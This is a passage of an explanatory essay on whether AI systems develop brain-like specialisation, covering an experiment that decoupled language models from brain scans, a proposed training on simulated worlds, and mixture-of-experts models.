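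*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) retrained some language models so that their activity no longer predicted brain scans of people reading a Harry Potter story, and retrained others in a way that preserved the match. The models that lost the match did worse on linguistic tasks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers caused the change. But the brain scans contain information about the story's meaning and grammar, which any system that understood the story would need, however it was organised. Removing whatever predicts the scans may therefore just remove knowledge of language.

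Training a network without human text would test whether such networks inherit brain-like features from that text. The network could learn entirely from simulated worlds in which some objects follow simple physics and others pursue goals, with no human description of either. If it still developed separate neurons for predicting the two kinds of object, human writing couldn't be the reason. Similarly, networks designed less like the brain would help test whether the shared features come from a shared design. The vision transformers that caught up with CORnet-S are a step in this direction, although they learned from much the same photographs taken by people.

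Engineers have deliberately built a kind of specialisation into some AI systems. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, so most of the model stays idle at any moment. Developers adopted this design mainly to reduce computation. That looks more like the energy explanation of the brain's modules than the interference explanation, and it shows that the same pressure can apply to brains and computers even if intelligence doesn't require specialisation. The experts needn't divide the work as the brain does. Han and colleagues cite a recent experiment in which other researchers trained the experts to specialise like the brain's networks. The model reasoned as well as before and became easier to interpret and steer. This shows that brain-like divisions are compatible with good performance, but not that they are necessary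 for it.
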